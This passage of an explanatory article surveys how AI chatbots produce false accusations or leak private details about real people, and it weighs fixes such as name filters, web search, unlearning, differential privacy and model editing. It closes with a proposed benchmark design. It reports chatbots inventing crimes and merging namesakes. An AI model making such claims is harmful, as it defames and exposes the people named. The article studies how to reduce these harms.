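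Search also shifts some errors to how the model handles the pages it finds. It can combine accurate pages about two people with the same name, as seems to have happened to MacIsaac, or misread a page about a false accusation as evidence that the accusation is true, as Bing did with Turley.

Web search doesn't change the model's weights, so the model could still produce the old answer when a question triggers no search or when an app uses the model without web access. The Canadian regulators noted that ChatGPT doesn't always search, so search did not fully address their concerns about accuracy.

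### Blocking a name

An output filter is the quickest way to stop a known false claim. Software checks both the user's question and the model's answer against OpenAI's blocklist. Engineers don't have to find out why the model produced the accusation, and the filter works even if the next answer would contain a different made-up crime.

Blocking all information about a person also hides what is true. Copilot's filter, for example, hid Bernklau's journalism along with the accusations. Magnussen and Böhme argue that giving no information about someone also takes away their control over how others see them.

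Filters that block a name also affect other people who share it. In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and stopped with an error message, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it again. Users found that several other names produced the same error, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT would also have been unable to name anyone else called Brian Hood. The block could also have interrupted a summary of a document that mentioned one of these names.

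A name filter can miss an answer that identifies someone by description, such as "the veteran court reporter in Tübingen". OpenAI's newer option of blocking a single false detail about a public figure lets the chatbot keep discussing that person, but it only suits errors that stay the same. It could stop a wrong birthday, but if a model falsely accuses someone of murder in one answer and fraud in the next, a block on the word "murder" won't catch the fraud claim.

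### Unlearning a detail

Machine unlearning changes the model's weights instead of hiding its output. One method, UnDial, which Szep and colleagues tested, works in three steps:

1. The original model reads the text that leads up to the detail and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities.
2. The software lowers the logit of the token to be forgotten and recalculates the probabilities.
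3. Further training adjusts the weights until the model produces the new probabilities by itself.

Older methods trained the model to get the detail wrong, which could make training unstable and damage the model's other abilities. UnDial reduces this risk by taking its training target from the model's own predictions.

Suppose a model completes "The runner lives in" with her real town 80% of the time, another town 15% and other words 5%. Lowering the real town's logit by 5 multiplies its weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

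| Next word | Before | Target after unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her real town | 80% | 2.6% |
| Another town | 15% | 73.0% |
| Anything else | 5% | 24.3% |

Unlearning nearly removes the true detail, but the model puts a false one in its place. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper about models that invent names of software packages, describes a trade-off between cautious unlearning, after which the model fluently fills the gap with new inventions, and aggressive unlearning, which makes the model less useful. Some researchers therefore train the model to answer "I'm not sure" as part of the unlearning.

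A few methods instead train the model on false replacements for true details, such as a made-up town. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that this substantially increased hallucinations on unrelated tasks. The paper proposes measuring a "hallucination cost", the increase in hallucinations divided by the amount successfully forgotten. For mixed answers, this kind of unlearning could be worse than doing nothing, because it protects one person's true details but may lead the model to make more false claims about people in general.

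### Other ways to limit leaks from fine-tuning

Szep and colleagues compared UnDial with three alternatives on models they had fine-tuned on hospital records and financial documents. Differential privacy adds random noise during training and limits how much any one record can change the model. Preference training uses pairs of texts, one with personal details and one with those details masked, to teach the model to prefer the masked version. Regularisation applies UnDial's idea during fine-tuning instead of afterwards.

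In one test on the discharge summaries, differential privacy did best, cutting the rate at which the model produced any name from the records by more than 60%. But training was unstable, results varied widely between runs, and some models began to repeat themselves. UnDial and preference training gave more consistent results and did much better when the researchers drew 32 answers for each prompt. Regularisation kept the models useful but left more personal data in them. Using differential privacy and preference training together did not combine their strengths.

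The researchers applied UnDial to one group of names and tested the model on others, so the results show whether unlearning some names protects other people in the same records, but not how reliably UnDial removes one person's name on request. They measured leakage but not what the models wrote in place of the names.

### Editing and correcting

Model editing targets a small part of a model's weights. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that starts from the model's false claims. It generates several answers to the same question, compares them with trusted evidence and with one another, and marks the unsupported passages. It then traces those passages to a small set of pathways inside the model and weakens them while trying to preserve everything else.

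This method suits false accusations better than UnDial does, because it looks for unsupported claims rather than a known private detail. But it needs trusted evidence, and there may be none about a private person. For example, no document states that Holmen has never killed anyone. None of the paper's four benchmarks consists of biographies of private people, though one of them, TOFU, is about fictional authors. If the murder story was a one-off guess, there may also be no stable pathway for the method to weaken.

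Weakening a pathway does not give a model the correct information. The paper notes that a model that lacks knowledge may need correction instead, and Magnussen and Böhme make a similar point about unlearning in general. They expect unlearning to handle a wrong fact, a wrong place or an outdated claim fairly easily, but not an error about someone's role. For example, removing the claim that Brian Hood was convicted of bribery would not teach a model that he exposed the bribery.

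Developers could fine-tune the model on the correct version, but this can damage its other knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a model that reached 93% accuracy on facts it already knew, then lost about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left the new facts out of training, so learning them caused the loss. Correcting one sentence about Hood would presumably do far less damage than teaching many new facts, but a company that handled thousands of requests this way would have to check for damage.

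### Removed details can come back, and other people's can appear

noyb argues that Holmen can't be sure the false output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. Retraining without someone's data is the most thorough form of unlearning, but it can expose other people.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopaedia text into which they had inserted email addresses, each only once. They prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and recorded which addresses it produced. They then deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the test. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that it had not revealed before. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds.

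Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance variation between training runs, the researchers retrained models on the full data. These models revealed fewer different addresses than those retrained after a deletion. The newly exposed addresses had been nearly memorised from the start. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) found a similar pattern earlier. Removing the most vulnerable training examples should have improved privacy 15-fold, but improved it only twofold because other examples became vulnerable.

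Adding data can expose people too. When Borkar and colleagues increased the number of addresses tenfold, the model revealed over seven times as many of the original addresses as before.

A detail that a model has stopped producing can also return. The researchers saved copies of the model throughout training and found that some addresses disappeared from its output and reappeared after it trained on similar text. They also identified 177 addresses that became extractable only after later training. When they removed later text containing the same names and retrained the model, all but 10 of these stayed hidden. The experiment shows that passing a test can't guarantee that an address will stay hidden after the next update. It doesn't measure how often deliberately unlearned details return, because the model had not gone through unlearning.

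These experiments used email addresses and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Names and home towns may behave differently, and removing one person from trillions of words is a much smaller change than deleting a tenth of the addresses. Even so, a company that checks only whether the complainant's details are gone would not notice if someone else's had appeared.

### How the measures compare

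| Measure | Effect on true private details | Effect on invented claims | Main cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking names before training | Reduces memorisation, but misses some names | Uncertain; may help if the whole name disappears | Loses useful facts; gaps may invite guesses |
| Removing duplicates | Reduces memorisation of copied text | Little direct effect | Leaves details that appear on different pages |
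| Training to abstain | Little direct effect | Reduces guesses | Loses some right answers |
| Refusing questions about private people | Reduces disclosure | Reduces them if the model refuses the whole question | Blocks legitimate questions |
| Web search | Can increase disclosure | Usually reduces them | Can confuse namesakes or misread pages |
| Blocking a name | Stops disclosure under that name | Stops claims under that name | Erases the person and their namesakes from answers |
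| Unlearning | Reduces recall of chosen details | May increase them unless the model also learns to abstain | Can expose other people's data |
| Editing or correcting the model | Depends on the target | Can reduce a stable false claim | Needs reliable evidence; may damage other knowledge |

Training a model to abstain and having it refuse questions about private people seem the most promising measures for someone like Holmen, because neither requires the company to know the false claim in advance. Bernklau and Hood have public work that people may want to find, so an accurate answer with sources would be better for them than no answer. A name filter makes most sense as a temporary measure while the company looks for something more precise.

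### What a benchmark would have to record

Researchers comparing these measures need a test that counts both leaks and inventions in the same answers. Suppose a company masks its training data, and the share of answers that give people's real home towns falls from 30% to 10%. This would count as a success on a leakage test even if false accusations had doubled. Counting only the answers that mix true details with false claims could also mislead, because removing the true town lowers that count but leaves the false accusation in place.

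*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) offers part of the solution. It scores the answers of models after unlearning separately for correctly recalled facts, plausible falsehoods, and fabricated content that is unrelated or incoherent. A benchmark for mixed answers would have to go further and record the following for each claim:

- whether it is true, false, outdated or impossible to check;
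- whether it reveals something private, and whether it accuses the person of wrongdoing;
- which of Magnussen and Böhme's eight kinds of error it contains, if any;
- whether the detail was in the question, the earlier conversation or a page the system fetched;
- whether the answer cites a source, and whether that source supports the claim.

The researchers would also need to save the details that Staufer and colleagues recommend for audits with each answer, and note whether web search was on. They should count refusals separately from wrong answers. The benchmark needs some questions that a chatbot should answer, such as what a journalist has written, so that it can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

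The people in the test matter as much as the scoring. The test should include private individuals, moderately known people such as local reporters, and celebrities, as well as invented people whose names give similar clues. Private participants would have to consent and check the answers themselves, because a published list of their true details would be a new leak and could end up in the next model's training data. To detect the side effects that Borkar and colleagues found, researchers would have to test people who had not asked for removal as well as those who had.

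Magnussen and Böhme want a benchmark to focus on errors that the model introduces, whether it gets the personal data from training, a search or the user. That would help engineers find the cause. But if a band council cancels a performer's concert because of a false answer, the performer is harmed just as much when the error came from a web page, so the researchers should also score the complete system's answer.

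Serious accusations may be rare, so the test has to be large. If one answer in 1,000 contains such an accusation, researchers need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They could ask the chatbot about each of 300 people ten times, then repeat this with web search switched off, for a total of 6,000 answers per model. Even this might be too few if the accusations concentrate on a handful of people. In that case, testing more people would help more than repeating the questions.
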